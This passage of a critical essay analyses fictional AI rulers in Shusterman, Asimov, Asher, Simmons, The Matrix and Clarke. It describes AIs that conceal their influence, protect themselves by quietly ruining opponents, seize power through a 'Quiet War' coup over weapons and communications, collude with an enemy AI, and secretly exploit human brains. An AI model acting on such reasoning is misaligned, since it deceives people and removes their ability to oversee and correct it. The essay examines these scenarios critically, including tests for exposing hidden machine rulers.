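Loopholes are also no use against a sudden catastrophe. Goddard returns, his head now attached to the body of Rowan's friend Tyger, and claims the leadership of his region. The world's senior scythes rule against him on Endura, an artificial island where the Thunderhead has no authority. Goddard has the island sunk, and the Thunderhead watches the senior scythes and thousands of others die. Curie seals Citra and Rowan in a vault, where the cold kills them but preserves their bodies. The Thunderhead then declares the whole human race unsavory and stops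 talking to everyone except Greyson.

The Thunderhead keeps running the power stations and hospitals, so nobody starves. But billions of people who had no part in the sinking lose a companion they have talked to all their lives, while Goddard loses nothing because it never spoke to him. The silence also makes Greyson, the only person it still talks to, enormously powerful. By the third book, a religious sect called the Tonists reveres him as a prophet, the Toll.

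### The ships

Goddard now rules most of North America, ends the quotas and encourages massacres of Tonists. A salvage crew recovers the vault, and Citra is revived and reveals evidence that scythes had long ago sabotaged attempts to settle other planets. Those settlements might have made gleaning unnecessary. The Thunderhead had kept out of the scythes' domain for generations, but scythes had broken the separation by secretly wrecking the Thunderhead's projects.

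The Thunderhead responds by helping people leave Earth. It has human workers build a fleet of starships on a Pacific atoll that the scythes' founders made invisible to it, and it creates a new AI, Cirrus, to travel with them. The ships carry the bodies of people whom scythes have gleaned, many of them Tonists. Scythe law forbids the Thunderhead to revive them on Earth but doesn't extend to other stars. Goddard attacks as the ships are leaving, and one of his own followers, Scythe Rand, kills him. Citra and Rowan escape on one of the ships.

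Faraday ends the scythes' power on Earth by setting off a fail-safe on the atoll, which the founders had left in case their order became corrupt. It releases engineered diseases that bring back random death, so nobody has to choose who dies any more. The remedy is grim, but humans designed it and chose to use it.

The Thunderhead never took command of the scythes, so the separation held in that narrow sense. It failed as non-interference, because the Thunderhead steered events through Greyson and planned around the scythes' laws. Much of the harm came from the ban on speech. If the Thunderhead could have published what it saw, ordinary people could have learned about the sabotage and about Goddard much sooner, and scythes would still have made their own decisions. People might eventually have found its advice impossible to ignore, which is a real danger with such a mind, but a public record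 of killings would have given it far less influence than that.

Shusterman also makes the rule look more wasteful than it would seem to the people living under it. He prints the Thunderhead's private thoughts between chapters, so readers know that it is kind and usually right. The founders couldn't read those thoughts when they were deciding whether to let a machine choose who dies. Their ban leads to thousands of deaths that a good Thunderhead could have prevented, but it might have saved everyone if the Thunderhead had turned out to be bad.

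## Quiet government by benevolent machines: Asimov's Machines and Asher's Polity

Everyone in Shusterman's trilogy knows that the Thunderhead governs and which matters it may not touch. People know much less under a quiet government, where human officials keep their posts while machines make the important decisions. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, machines govern so discreetly that the world's highest official hasn't noticed.

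### Small faults in a perfect economy

By 2052 the Earth consists of four Regions, each with a Machine that plans its economy. The Machines can't enforce their plans, but officials and managers follow them because the plans work. Famine, unemployment and war are over. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, thinks the Machines came just in time. People had always fought over questions that seemed to allow no compromise, such as whether Europe would be Catholic or Protestant, and the fighting never settled any of them. With atomic weapons, humanity might not have survived the next such war.

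Byerley is worried because the Machines seem to be making mistakes. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are falling short, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying off workers. In the Eastern Region, waste was about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover in the Machine's early years and has since risen, though it is still under a tenth of one per cent. Ching, who runs the Region, says that a bigger economy is more complicated. That explains only part of the increase, since his yeast industry has grown twentyfold and the rate of waste almost a hundredfold.

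Nobody can find the fault by inspecting a Machine, because no human understands how it works. Its builders used one artificial brain to do the calculations for a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps. When Byerley asked a Machine to account for the surplus steel, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

So Byerley toured the Regions and asked about the people involved. In the East, Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant when a more efficient rival opened in the same city, and the Machine had not warned him. The canal fell behind because of a cave-in. The Machine then found that the engineer, Francisco Villafranca, had not allowed for heavy rain. Villafranca protested that the Machine had first given a different answer, and resigned. The Northern company that ran the Spanish mines was selling them to local owners. Vrasayana, Villafranca, at least one man at the mining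 company and five directors of World Steel all belonged to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resented taking instructions from machines.

Byerley concludes that the members are ignoring the Machines to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the Society and make everyone in an executive or technical post swear that they don't belong to it, although he admits that this would restrict some civil liberties. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the plan will fail and that the Machines are already dealing with the Society.

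### Calvin's inference

Asimov's robots obey three laws. Under the First Law they may not harm people or let them come to harm. They must also obey human orders that don't conflict with the First Law, and protect their own existence as long as doing so conflicts with neither of the others. Calvin reasons from these laws and from what Byerley has learned on his tour:

1. Nobody can feed a Machine false data. It rejects any figure that clashes with everything else it knows, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa.
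2. Nobody can effectively disobey it. When an executive departs from his instructions, his disobedience becomes data for the next problem, and the Machine allows for it.
3. If the Machines are neither broken, nor misinformed, nor disobeyed, they must intend the faults.
4. They work for all humanity and not for any one person, so the First Law forbids them to harm humanity as a whole or to let it come to harm by doing nothing.
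5. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the likeliest cause of disruption in future is the destruction of the Machines.
6. The Machines must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake. They do it by easing their enemies out of positions of influence, hurting them as little as possible.

Self-preservation ranks last among a robot's three duties, but Calvin makes it the Machines' first concern just by changing whom the First Law protects.

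Her second step is easy to check with numbers. Suppose a Machine needs 100 tons from an executive who always delivers 10 per cent less than it orders. It orders about 111 tons (100 divided by 0.9), and the executive delivers 100, believing that he has resisted the Machine's control. If he starts delivering 20 per cent less, the Machine raises the order to 125 tons.

This works only if he is predictable. If he cuts anything from nothing to 20 per cent, depending on his mood, an order for 111 tons will produce between 89 and 111. This hardly matters when thousands of executives disobey separately, because most of their errors cancel out. The errors would add up if the executives all cut by the same unexpected amount in the same week, but they would need an organisation to agree on that. The Machine also can't correct for an executive who makes 90 tons whatever the order is. It can only get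 the other ten tons elsewhere or arrange for him to lose his job. The Machines therefore have a good reason, which Calvin doesn't give, to tolerate individual rebels and break up a society of them.

### Testing her case

Calvin's theory fits the facts, but it would fit almost any others too. If World Steel had met demand exactly, she could have taken that as proof of how well the Machine plans. When World Steel misses, she infers that the Machine intended the miss. She also takes the Machine's refusal to explain as a sign that an explanation exists and would upset people, but a Machine with a fault it couldn't diagnose might give the same answer.

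Byerley could have collected better evidence without understanding the Machines. He knows that several people in trouble belong to the Society, but not how many members are prospering or how many non-members have had similar bad luck. The members are mostly directors and heads of factories, so some of them would appear on any list of struggling businesses. One of the faults that first worried him, the layoffs at Tientsin, has no known connection with the Society. Ching attributes them to the difficulty of predicting which flavours of yeast people will want. Several thousand workers lost their jobs there, and those who didn't want other work had to move to Ceylon. Either the Machine makes ordinary mistakes, or it will uproot thousands of bystanders for reasons that Calvin hasn't found.

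Her one prediction is that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he tries to ban the Society, but banning a club of rich industrialists would be difficult anyway.

If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and the Machine gave him figures that would bring down part of a canal, replaced them with correct ones afterwards, and let him take the blame. Nobody died, as far as the head of the Region remembers. Calvin says the Machines may do people only minimal harm, and only to save a greater number, but that rule is loose if it allows a planned cave-in.

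The weakest part of Calvin's argument is the claim that destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of economic disruption. Byerley reluctantly accepts this, and her case for the Machines' self-preservation rests on it. Moments later she tells him that only the Machines know what is good for humanity. It could be a farming society with fewer people, or a rigid caste system, and the Machines would then have to lead everyone there, preferably without telling them. Sending 3.3 billion people back to the land would be the greatest economic disruption in history, so she can't hold both views. She could drop the claim about disruption, because the Machines would need to survive and stay in control whatever they had decided was good for people. That would better support her conclusion, but it would remove the reassuring suggestion that the Machines only want to keep the economy running.

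Calvin thinks the Machines stay silent because people would be unhappy, and their pride would be hurt, if they knew that something else was running their affairs. (Williamson's humanoids dealt with unhappiness by surgery.) Yet she tells the stories that make up *I, Robot* to a journalist who has mentioned that his agency can reach three billion people. Either she doubts that the knowledge would do much harm or she thinks people should have it anyway.

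Byerley may be part of the same arrangement. Calvin believes he is a robot built to look human, but nobody can prove it because he had his body atomised at his death. Years earlier, she had told him that a robot would make an ideal ruler and would step down after a decent term without revealing what it was, since the truth would hurt people. If she is right, a machine also held the highest human office in the world, the one best placed to oversee the Machines. It would also mean that two kinds of robot, both bound to protect people, disagreed about how to deal with the Society for Humanity. Byerley would have banned it by law, while the Machines quietly ruined a few careers. The Machines' method was gentler, and Vrasayana even got a job at the rival plant. But it gave the Society's members no chance to fight back in public, as they could have done against a ban, because the bankruptcies looked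 like bad luck.

Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war, and economic forces it didn't understand. Much of this is true, and anyone who lived through a famine or a slump would probably have welcomed the Machines. But people could study famines and slumps, and learned to prevent some of them. A drought doesn't get worse because someone tries to build a reservoir, whereas the Machines act specifically against people who want more control. Byerley calls the prospect horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

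### The Zeroth Law

Asimov gave Calvin's revised law a name 35 years later, in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Its main characters are two robots, Daneel Olivaw, who looks human, and Giskard, who can secretly read and adjust people's minds. Daneel comes to believe that a duty to humanity must rank above the duty to any single person, and calls this the Zeroth Law. They discover that Amadiro, a roboticist from one of the older colonies, means to make the Earth's crust radioactive within a few decades. Giskard tampers with Amadiro's mind to stop him, but lets a slower version of the plan go ahead because a dying Earth will push its people to settle the galaxy. He can't be certain this is for the best, and the doubt destroys his brain. Before he shuts down, he passes his mental powers to Daneel.

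The Machines sacrifice an iodine plant and Giskard sacrifices the Earth under the same law, which sets no upper limit on what a robot may give up for humanity's sake. To follow it, a robot must also make a very difficult forecast. It can see whether one person is hurt, but humanity is an abstraction, and harm to it may take centuries to appear. Giskard dies because he isn't sure he decided correctly, which leaves Daneel, who doesn't share his doubts, in charge. His death is therefore a weak safeguard, even though it stops an unsure robot from acting.

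Daneel continues to guide people for some twenty thousand years. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) he is Eto Demerzel, the chief adviser to a galactic emperor, and under another false name he steers the mathematician Hari Seldon into developing psychohistory, a science that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. Psychohistory would supply the forecasts that Giskard lacked. It also gives Daneel a better reason for secrecy than sparing human pride, because its predictions fail if the population knows about them.

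Daneel eventually leaves one major decision to a human. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), a traveller called Golan Trevize has to choose the galaxy's future, and he picks Galaxia, a plan to merge every living thing in it into one shared mind. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he finds Daneel living inside the Moon and learns that Daneel was behind the plan. Daneel's brain is failing, and he intends to merge it with a child's so that he can see the work through. Galaxia appeals to him partly because a single organism would be easier to protect than an abstraction, so he would be remaking humanity to suit the law that protects it. Trevize, whom nobody had elected, consented on everyone's behalf without knowing who had arranged the choice.

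### The Quiet War

In British writer Neal Asher's Polity novels, by contrast, everyone knows that machines rule, although the change of rulers happened quietly. SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal* dates the first full-length one, *Gridlinked*, to 2001, calls the setting a "galaxy-wide imperium governed by AIs", and notes the influence of Banks's Culture.

In Asher's summary of the history for new readers, rival governments and corporations used AIs for their own gain as people spread through the solar system. A scientist then linked his mind to an AI, invented faster-than-light travel and died of the strain, and many groups left to found colonies. Soon afterwards the AIs decided that "enough is enough" and took over. Asher's version for his publisher, *An Introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, calls this "a relatively bloodless coup known as the Quiet War". ISFDB's *Polity Universe*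 dates the coup to somewhere between 2050 and 2250, so the AIs have ruled for roughly two centuries or more by the time of the main novels, set in the 2430s and 2440s.

The third of these, *Brass Man* (2005), explains how the coup worked. According to a passage in Goodreads' *Brass Man Quotes*, the AIs set themselves up as corporations, grew very rich and hired human mercenaries. When national leaders ordered an attack, the order either failed to arrive or had no effect. Leaders who tried to have the AIs destroyed found that they had no weapons, didn't control the buildings and ships they were in, and faced both superior forces and hostile public opinion. The public had long despised its politicians and soon saw that the AIs did the job better. *Brass Man* adds that it is hard to stir people to revolution when they are "extremely comfortable and well off".

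The leaders lost because the AIs controlled their communications and weapons, and would have lost however unhappy the public had been. Comfort explains only why nobody else fought. The public's inaction is also weak evidence of consent, since people may stay home because they are content with their rulers or merely because they think a revolt isn't worth the risk. The passage also reads like an encyclopedia entry written in a later century, under the government whose rise it describes. Kara.Reviews' *The Line of Polity* infers that the AIs rule because they are better at it and not because they conquered anyone, which is about half right, given the mercenaries.

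The AIs provide protection as well as comfort, so even citizens who distrust them have a practical reason to keep them as rulers. Once the Polity has spread over a large region of space, it meets the prador, giant crab-like aliens who attack at once and start a war that kills billions. The prador detest AI and don't use it. Asher says this turned the war in the Polity's favor, because its AIs could design and build warships much faster.

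Asher approves of the arrangement. In a 2017 interview that Asher (2020) posted as *Interview for Ali Mirenayat*, he calls the Polity books "utopian" and says their benevolent AIs lack the drives of human politicians, whose scramble for power and money he regards as a product of evolution. An AI need not be built with a primate's love of status, but whatever drives Asher's AIs do have still led them to acquire a great deal of money and then all the power.

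Asher is much less trusting of human rulers. When Barnes & Noble asked him in *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men* which of his inventions frightened him most, he first named endless torture, then something "closer to home" from another series, technology that lets an authoritarian government control its people completely. The Polity's AIs have machinery at least as powerful, so Asher's optimism depends almost entirely on their character.

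### Governors, Separatists and the border

An AI called Earth Central rules the Polity, with lesser AIs beneath it. Gates called runcibles move people instantly between planets, and the AI that controls a planet's runcible usually governs the planet as well. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Brass Man*, humans have considerable freedom while the AIs make all the important decisions.

*Line War* (Asher, 2008) shows what this means for a small community. The two million people of the farming planet Klurhammon didn't want a runcible. They said they were too few to need one, though really they disliked visitors. Asher writes, "It was not their decision to make." The Polity installed the runcible, and its AI became, in effect, the governor. People objected, but few visitors came, exports became more profitable, and the objections died away. The AIs had correctly judged what the locals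 would tolerate, as they had in the Quiet War.

The people of Klurhammon had no say in choosing their governor, but nothing suggests that it is a bad one. When an enemy warship arrives twenty years later, Earth Central tells the governor to escape. It could easily do so, but it stays to do what it can for the inhabitants. It fires its weak weapons, warns everyone to run and hide, and is destroyed within seconds, along with fifty thousand people.

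They may have little say in larger matters either. According to the fan-written TV Tropes page *The Polity*, only a few ruling AIs get to vote, and only when Earth Central chooses to let them. Citizenship itself depends on passing an intelligence test, so the government can decide whose objections it has to hear. A passage from *Brass Man* on Goodreads describes protests when some humans failed to qualify while every AI and some particularly bright pigs succeeded.

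The Separatists want their worlds to leave the Polity and its AIs. Asher mostly writes them as terrorists, and his hero, Ian Cormac, is an agent of Earth Central Security who hunts them. Their demand is reasonable, but the novels give it little support. According to TV Tropes, only two worlds have ever left. One became a theocracy, used an antimatter bomb on a Polity city, and was annihilated in return. The other came back eighty years later, its people reduced to primitive tribes. These cases show that a world may leave, but they aren't evidence that worlds need AIs to prosper, because Asher chose both outcomes. TV Tropes also criticizes him for repeatedly using his stories to argue for rule by AI.

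Individuals can leave more easily. The opening of *Line War* describes a steady flow of humans and AIs emigrating beyond the border, called the Line, in search of something new or to escape something old. Anyone who can make a living out there has a real way out, and a better one than most citizens of a dictatorship have. But the Line keeps moving outwards in many places, so the emigrants' descendants may end up inside it.

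Worlds in the Polity's path can join in several ways, and the AIs rarely have to invade. TV Tropes reports that the Polity officially leaves other governments alone but lets its citizens arm foreign rebels, as long as the weapons are not military grade. Even so, Polity civilian equipment is far better than what a backward regime has. If the regime harms a Polity citizen in return, the Polity no longer leaves it alone. The policy therefore lets the government avoid direct involvement while its citizens prepare the way for a takeover, and the AIs are surely clever enough to foresee this.

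The main example is Masada, in *The Line of Polity* (2003). A religious elite, the Theocracy, lives in orbiting habitats and forces the population below to work by threatening it with lasers. An underground movement on the surface is eager for the Polity to arrive, and with Polity equipment it rises against its rulers. Asher made this an easy case, since few readers will regret the end of the Theocracy. In an older interview on his blog, he says the Theocracy was a one-off and adds, "I needed some bad guys." Klurhammon, where people were merely private and a little rude, is a harder test of the Polity's right to move in. The planet Spatterjay is a "ward" of the Polity but not part of it.

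### AIs that go bad

SelfAwarePatterns' *The Technician* (2025) describes the AIs as ruling humanity "more or less benignly", but warns that "more or less" is a large qualification. The best-known offender is Penny Royal, which lost its mind during the prador war, and Asher blames orders that no soldier should have to obey. Afterwards it lived in the devastated zone between the two powers and sold people their dearest wishes, with grotesque results. Letson (2023), in *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*, calls it godlike but very disturbed. In the Transformation trilogy it may be trying to atone. Other warships and war drones came out of the fighting with contempt for the humans they had defended.

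These AIs began with the character Asher relies on, but experience changed it. A passage in *Brass Man* compares AIs to abused children, with humans as the parents, and adds that this does not excuse them. That settles who is to blame, but people living under AIs need to know how often AIs will change in this way and what the other AIs will do about it.

Erebus, the enemy in *Line War*, is the most serious case. It once controlled a Polity dreadnought, deserted after the war, and merged with other AIs, some of them against their will. It also adopted the technology of the Jain, an extinct species whose devices give their users great power while taking control of them. Erebus attacks Klurhammon. A reader's review on LibraryThing's *Line War* page describes the ending. Cormac discovers that the Polity's ruling AI has been colluding with Erebus almost from the start because it thought humanity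 was stagnating. Millions of people, perhaps billions, have died. Cormac kills the ruling AI, and one of its subordinate minds takes its place.

This is the reasoning of Asimov's Zeroth Law, though it isn't called that here. Earth Central decided that stagnation was harming humanity as a whole and accepted a war as the cure, much as Giskard accepted a dying Earth. If the comfort that kept people from rebelling also made them stagnate, the AIs had helped to create the problem. The AI on Klurhammon died defending its people against an attack that Earth Central had helped to bring about.

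### Hidden rulers and open ones

The Polity is more open than Asimov's Earth about who governs. Its people know that AIs govern them, so they can complain, emigrate or join the Separatists. Members of Asimov's Society for Humanity strongly suspect the Machines but can't point to anything the Machines have done to them. They also couldn't tell whether a Machine was hiding its influence out of kindness or to exploit them.

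The Polity is much more open about who is in charge than about what they are doing. The history quoted at the start of *Line War* mentions rumours of larger conflicts whose details "are never very clear". The most famous human in the Polity, the supposedly immortal Horace Blegg, discovers that he is a creation of Earth Central, which uses him to see life from ground level and to act as a mythical guardian. TV Tropes calls him another of Earth Central's schemes. Like Byerley and Daneel, he lets people believe that a fellow human is helping to shape events.

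Asimov's people are somewhat better off than Asher's when it comes to consent. They take the Machines' economic advice freely and could presumably vote to stop. But they never agreed to let the Machines choose who may run a factory, and the Machines would already be working against anyone who proposed abolishing them. Asher's people agreed to nothing in advance, but they have somewhere to go if they object. Asimov's four Regions cover the whole Earth, and the story mentions no community that does without a Machine.

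Both governments are worst at correcting their own mistakes. Calvin points out that each of the four Machines assumes the other three are right, so a single faulty one would mislead the others rather than be corrected by them. Nobody can inspect the Machines, and they refuse to explain themselves. If they chose a caste system, their human partners could not find out until they were living in one.

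The Polity's AIs are at least separate individuals. They quarrel, desert and fight one another, which occasionally produces an AI like Erebus but also means that others will oppose it. Cormac, however, is the one who stops Earth Central, not a rival AI. Another reader on LibraryThing is pleased that he is now "the bogeyman" who will keep its successor honest. He is a weak safeguard, because he found out only as a senior agent whose investigation happened to lead him there, and he can travel through space unaided, which was supposed to be impossible for a human. Earth Central's successor has good reason to make sure that no later agent has either advantage.

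## Apparent freedom that serves the machines: Hyperion and The Matrix

Calvin believes that Asimov's Machines hide their influence for people's benefit, but a machine could also hide its influence in order to use people. *Concealed exploitation* is an arrangement that humans mistake for freedom or alliance but that exists to extract something from them, such as energy or the use of their brains. Like quiet government, it can leave human officials in their posts and most people comfortable.

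Exploitation differs from quiet government partly in who benefits. Machines that govern for people's sake keep them comfortable for their own good. An exploiter keeps them comfortable only to get what it wants, and will stop once it finds an easier way to get it. The two also differ in how people would respond if they were told everything. That test isn't enough, because people may resent a secret ruler that really does serve them, as Byerley did, and they may also agree to be used. A commuter might gladly lend a railway company her brain for a moment in return for a lifetime of free travel. The company exploits her if it hides the deal and she would have refused its real terms.

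### The TechnoCore

Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) tell a single story. In the 29th century most people belong to the Hegemony, a union of planets linked by farcasters, portals that take travellers instantly from one world to another. According to Chachra's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* (2024), people use them as casually as the subway. The rich own houses whose rooms are on different planets. AIs built and run the farcaster network, called the Web.

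The AIs' own civilisation is the TechnoCore. Shmoop's *The TechnoCore* quotes *Hyperion*'s statement that the AIs "had peacefully seceded from human control" more than three centuries earlier. They now advise the government, mostly through a spokesman called Councilor Albedo, and can predict almost 99 per cent of human events up to two centuries ahead. Only the AIs are really independent in this apparent alliance between two independent peoples. Humans have their own starships, but these take so long between stars that the Hegemony couldn't function without the portals. Nobody in the government knows where the Core's hardware is.

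The Core has three factions. The Stables favour living alongside humanity, the Volatiles want to get rid of it, and the Ultimates care only about building an Ultimate Intelligence, a machine god that could predict everything. The planet Hyperion is the main gap in the Core's predictions. It has tombs that travel backwards through time, guarded by the Shrike, a creature of metal blades that impales people on a steel tree. According to EBSCO, the machine god will have a rival, a human Ultimate Intelligence with three parts. One part, Empathy, has fled into the past to avoid the conflict, and the Shrike's victims are bait to draw it out.

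Life in the Web looks much like life in the Culture until it emerges that the Core secretly lives in the farcaster network and uses the brains of people passing through. Palmer (1999), who discusses Simmons alongside Banks in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza*, describes this as the return of work to a society that thought it had abolished it. The humans "have in fact been working for the Core", although machines seem to do everything while people play.

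A passenger who felt nothing and got to work on time might not mind much. But the arrangement was never likely to last, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 150 billion people each make ten trips a day, and each trip gives the Core a thousandth of a second of one brain's time. The total is 1.5 billion seconds a day, which about 17,000 brains would supply if the Core used them round the clock. A million permanently connected captives would supply nearly sixty times as much, and the Core wouldn't have to run a transport system for them.

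The Core has planned something like this. Fleets that appear to belong to the Ousters, humans who live in deep space, attack the Web. Albedo offers the government a bomb that will kill every Ouster, and suggests sheltering billions of people from its effects in the ancient labyrinths beneath several planets. The Core actually means to kill most of humanity and keep the rest underground as a supply of neurons, maintained by cruciforms, parasites that bring their hosts back from death. A priest, Father Duré, has already walked through a labyrinth filled with emaciated bodies, apparently a glimpse of the future.

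### How Gladstone finds out

Meina Gladstone, who leads the Hegemony, already suspects the Core. Some of its AIs have told her that humanity can choose between certain extermination and a war with an uncertain outcome, and she has deliberately let a war begin. But she doesn't know where the Core is or how to hurt it.

Gladstone learns this from three sources. The Consul, a former diplomat, visits the Ousters, who tell him that they have attacked only Hyperion and that somebody else is burning the Web's planets. An admiral then sends her a recording in which a supposed Ouster corpse destroys itself during an examination, as the bodies of the Core's human-looking agents do. Finally, Joseph Severn, a Core-created AI copy of the poet John Keats in a human body, learns from an AI called Ummon that the Core is in the farcasters. He tells Gladstone this in a dream.

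Ummon has his own reasons for talking. According to Krekeler's scene-by-scene summary of the second novel, the machine god would feed on Ummon's data and energy until nothing was left of him. The secret gets out because of this split within the Core. But Ummon is no friend of humanity. Earlier, he warns another pair of visitors that ignorance is their shield, and after telling them a good deal he destroys one of them, Severn's twin.

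Gladstone takes Admiral Singh and General Morpurgo to a remote planet where she hopes the Core can't listen, although they travel there by farcaster, the machinery she suspects. Singh decides she has gone mad and draws a pistol on her, and Morpurgo kills him. Singh is wrong, but his reaction is understandable, since the head of government wants to wreck civilisation because of a dream.

Gladstone broadcasts the truth to everyone and has the fleet destroy the portal network, while Morpurgo dies setting off the Core's bomb inside it. The attacking ships stop, and turn out to be empty. Krekeler lists the harm caused by losing the network. Thousands of people die or lose limbs because they are halfway through a portal, and millions more die in homes that have no other way in or out. Hundreds of thousands go insane when their constant supply of data stops. Some parents who left for work that morning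 are now eleven years' travel from their children. Chachra compares this with the halt in air travel in 2020, when she saw the people closest to her only on a screen for fifteen months. Gladstone gives herself up to a mob, which kills her.

The mob's reaction makes it harder to know what people would say if they knew about the Core. They had just learned about it, and they turned on the woman who had freed them from it. Perhaps they would have preferred to keep the portals and let the Core go on using their brains. But the Core had already withdrawn that bargain, so their choice was between losing the Web and losing nearly everyone in it.

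Krekeler mentions that some worlds celebrated the end of the Web. Chachra recalls the ocean planet Maui-Covenant, whose people rebelled to avoid joining it and lost. Portals then connected them to every other world, and tourists and extractive industries soon ruined their islands. Humans did this to other humans without being told to, so exposing the Core would not have ended all the exploitation in the Hegemony. According to a passage reprinted in Shmoop's *Betrayal Quotes in Hyperion*, elements of the Core and "their human counterparts in the fledgling government" also planned the death of Old Earth, which the public blames on an accident.

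The Core survives in the sequels, *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), where it provides a revived Catholic Church with resurrection by cruciform and again uses the brains of the people who accept the cruciform.

### Zion

In *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, machines have won a war against humanity and keep people in pods to draw energy from their bodies. The machines also create the comfort these people experience, by keeping their minds in a simulation of the late 20th century. A hacker called Neo learns this from Morpheus, one of a small band of rebels, who offers him a pill that will wake him.

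The scheme makes no sense as engineering. A resting body gives off about 100 watts, all of which comes from its food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food. In Neil Gaiman's tie-in story "Goliath", they use people for computation instead, which is more plausible and very close to Simmons's version.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists *The Matrix* with *The Truman Show* among its disguised zoos, and the simulation fits the strict definition well. The people inside aren't especially happy. Smith, a program that polices the simulation, says that an earlier version was a paradise, but people's minds kept rejecting it and the machines lost whole "crops" of them.

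One rebel, Cypher, knows the truth and wants to return to the Matrix. While enjoying a simulated steak, he agrees to betray his friends in return for a life as someone rich and important. He insists on remembering nothing, so even he finds the arrangement acceptable only if he doesn't know about it.

The people who leave the simulation live in Zion, a city deep underground. They govern themselves, raise children and plan the war. Morpheus says they have been fighting for a hundred years. But in *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the simulation, tells Neo that the machines have destroyed Zion five times and are about to do it again.

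The Architect explains the system roughly as follows:

1. About 99 per cent of people accept the simulation if they have a choice, even one they are barely aware of.
2. The few who refuse would eventually bring the whole system down if they stayed inside.
3. The machines therefore let some of them escape, and Zion gathers them in one place.
4. The refusals also build up into an anomaly in the program, which one person, the One, comes to carry.
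5. A prophecy leads the One to the Architect, who asks him to return the code he carries so that the simulation can restart.
6. The machines destroy Zion, and the One picks 23 people from the simulation to found it again.

The Architect says that if Neo refuses, the simulation will crash and kill everyone connected to it. With Zion destroyed too, humanity would go extinct.

Zion is a clear example of a sham preserve. The machines hardly touch its internal affairs between one destruction of the city and the next. A person could be born there, serve on its council and die of old age without meeting any interference, and that daily freedom is real. But the machines decided that the city should exist, how long it should last and what its people should believe about their rebellion. The Oracle, who gives the rebels the prophecy, is a program. Like Stapledon's Symbiotics, the machines mostly leave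 the preserve alone and interfere secretly when it matters most.

Most people who doubt the simulation evidently stay in it rather than leave for Zion, and the machines need to remove only those determined enough to be dangerous. The city has about a quarter of a million inhabitants, judging by a remark that the machines are sending one soldier for each of them, whereas one per cent of even a single billion people would be ten million.

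Neo could reasonably doubt all of this, since the Architect wants something from him. The Architect's predictions also don't fully come true. Neo chooses to save the woman he loves. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Smith has begun copying himself over everyone in the simulation and threatens the machines as well. Neo goes to the machines and offers to stop Smith in exchange for peace, and he dies doing it. The machines withdraw from Zion, and the Architect promises that those who want to leave the simulation may do so.

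This is a much better arrangement, because people can now leave without being slaughtered later. But the machines still depend on the people in the pods, so they lose energy whenever someone leaves. In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), shortages have led the machines to fight one another, Zion is gone, and a new program that runs the simulation is far less tolerant of people leaving.

### The Overlords' employer

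In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the rulers are sincerely kind but still can't be trusted with humanity's future. Aliens called the Overlords arrive in huge ships over the world's cities and end war and poverty with very little force. When a bullfight goes ahead despite their ban on cruelty to animals, they make the whole crowd feel the bull's pain. The Overlords leave most government to humans, and within a few decades people have little to complain about.

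The Overlords hide their appearance for fifty years, and when they finally show themselves, they look like the devils of Christian legend. They also limit human technology, because Karellen, who supervises the Earth, says that the stars are not for humans.

The Overlords' real purpose becomes clear when children all over the world develop mental powers and stop responding to their parents. The children are becoming part of the Overmind, a vast communal intelligence that the Overlords serve and don't fully understand. The Overlords came to keep humanity from destroying itself before this could happen, and to stop it from stumbling into psychic research that might harm other minds. They can't join the Overmind themselves, and Karellen compares them to midwives who can never give birth. There are no more human children, and the parents either kill themselves or grow old and die. The changed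 children finally leave, using up the Earth as they go.

It is hard to say who benefits here. The Overmind grows, and the children may have gained something beyond human understanding, though none of them tells a parent this in words the parent could understand. The adults get a golden age but lose their future. The Overlords get little except a chance to study a process they cannot undergo themselves. If they extract nothing for themselves, they aren't exploiting people, but they are managing them towards an end they would almost certainly have rejected.

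Someone who knew everything about Karellen's character would have found him patient, humane and often sad, and would have trusted him. They would have judged him correctly but still could not have predicted what was coming, because he took his instructions from elsewhere.

### The same comfort either way

Albedo suggests that people shelter from a weapon, as a caring adviser might have. An exploiter that needs its people calm will give them good advice nearly all the time, because it would lose their trust if it gave bad advice. Readers can have the same doubt about the motives of a single helpful machine, such as the robot cat Aineko in Stross's *Accelerando*.

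Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Free travel between planets doesn't help the Hegemony judge whether the machines are friends or parasites, because either would have provided it. The size of a gift doesn't help either if the giver expects to gain more than it gives up.

Asking for an inspection is better. Suppose a carer would open its machinery to independent inspectors six times in ten, and an exploiter only once in ten. If the machine agrees, the odds that it is a carer rise sixfold. If it refuses, the odds that it is an exploiter rise only 2.25 times (0.9 divided by 0.4), because carers sometimes refuse too. Asimov's Machines wouldn't explain themselves, and Calvin took that for kindness. The Core evades questions too, but this doesn't prove much. When Severn asks Albedo over dinner about a rumour that the Core has built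 a copy of Old Earth, Albedo makes jokes at his expense. Gladstone asks where the Core's hardware is and has to learn the answer from somebody else.

The Hegemony could have tested, without the Core's cooperation, whether travellers' brains do some of the Core's computing. If they do, the Core's forecasts should get slower or worse on days when few people travel. Closing a random tenth of the portals for a week, several times over, might have shown this. The Core could have hidden the effect by cutting back its secret projects first to maintain its forecasts, but only if it had anticipated the test.

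The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists John Carpenter's film *They Live* (1988) among its stories of hidden alien masters. In the film, a drifter finds a way to audit his society by luck. Special sunglasses show him commands to obey hidden in every advertisement, and inhuman faces on many of the rich. He can check what he sees by lending someone the glasses, although he has to beat up his best friend to get him to try them.

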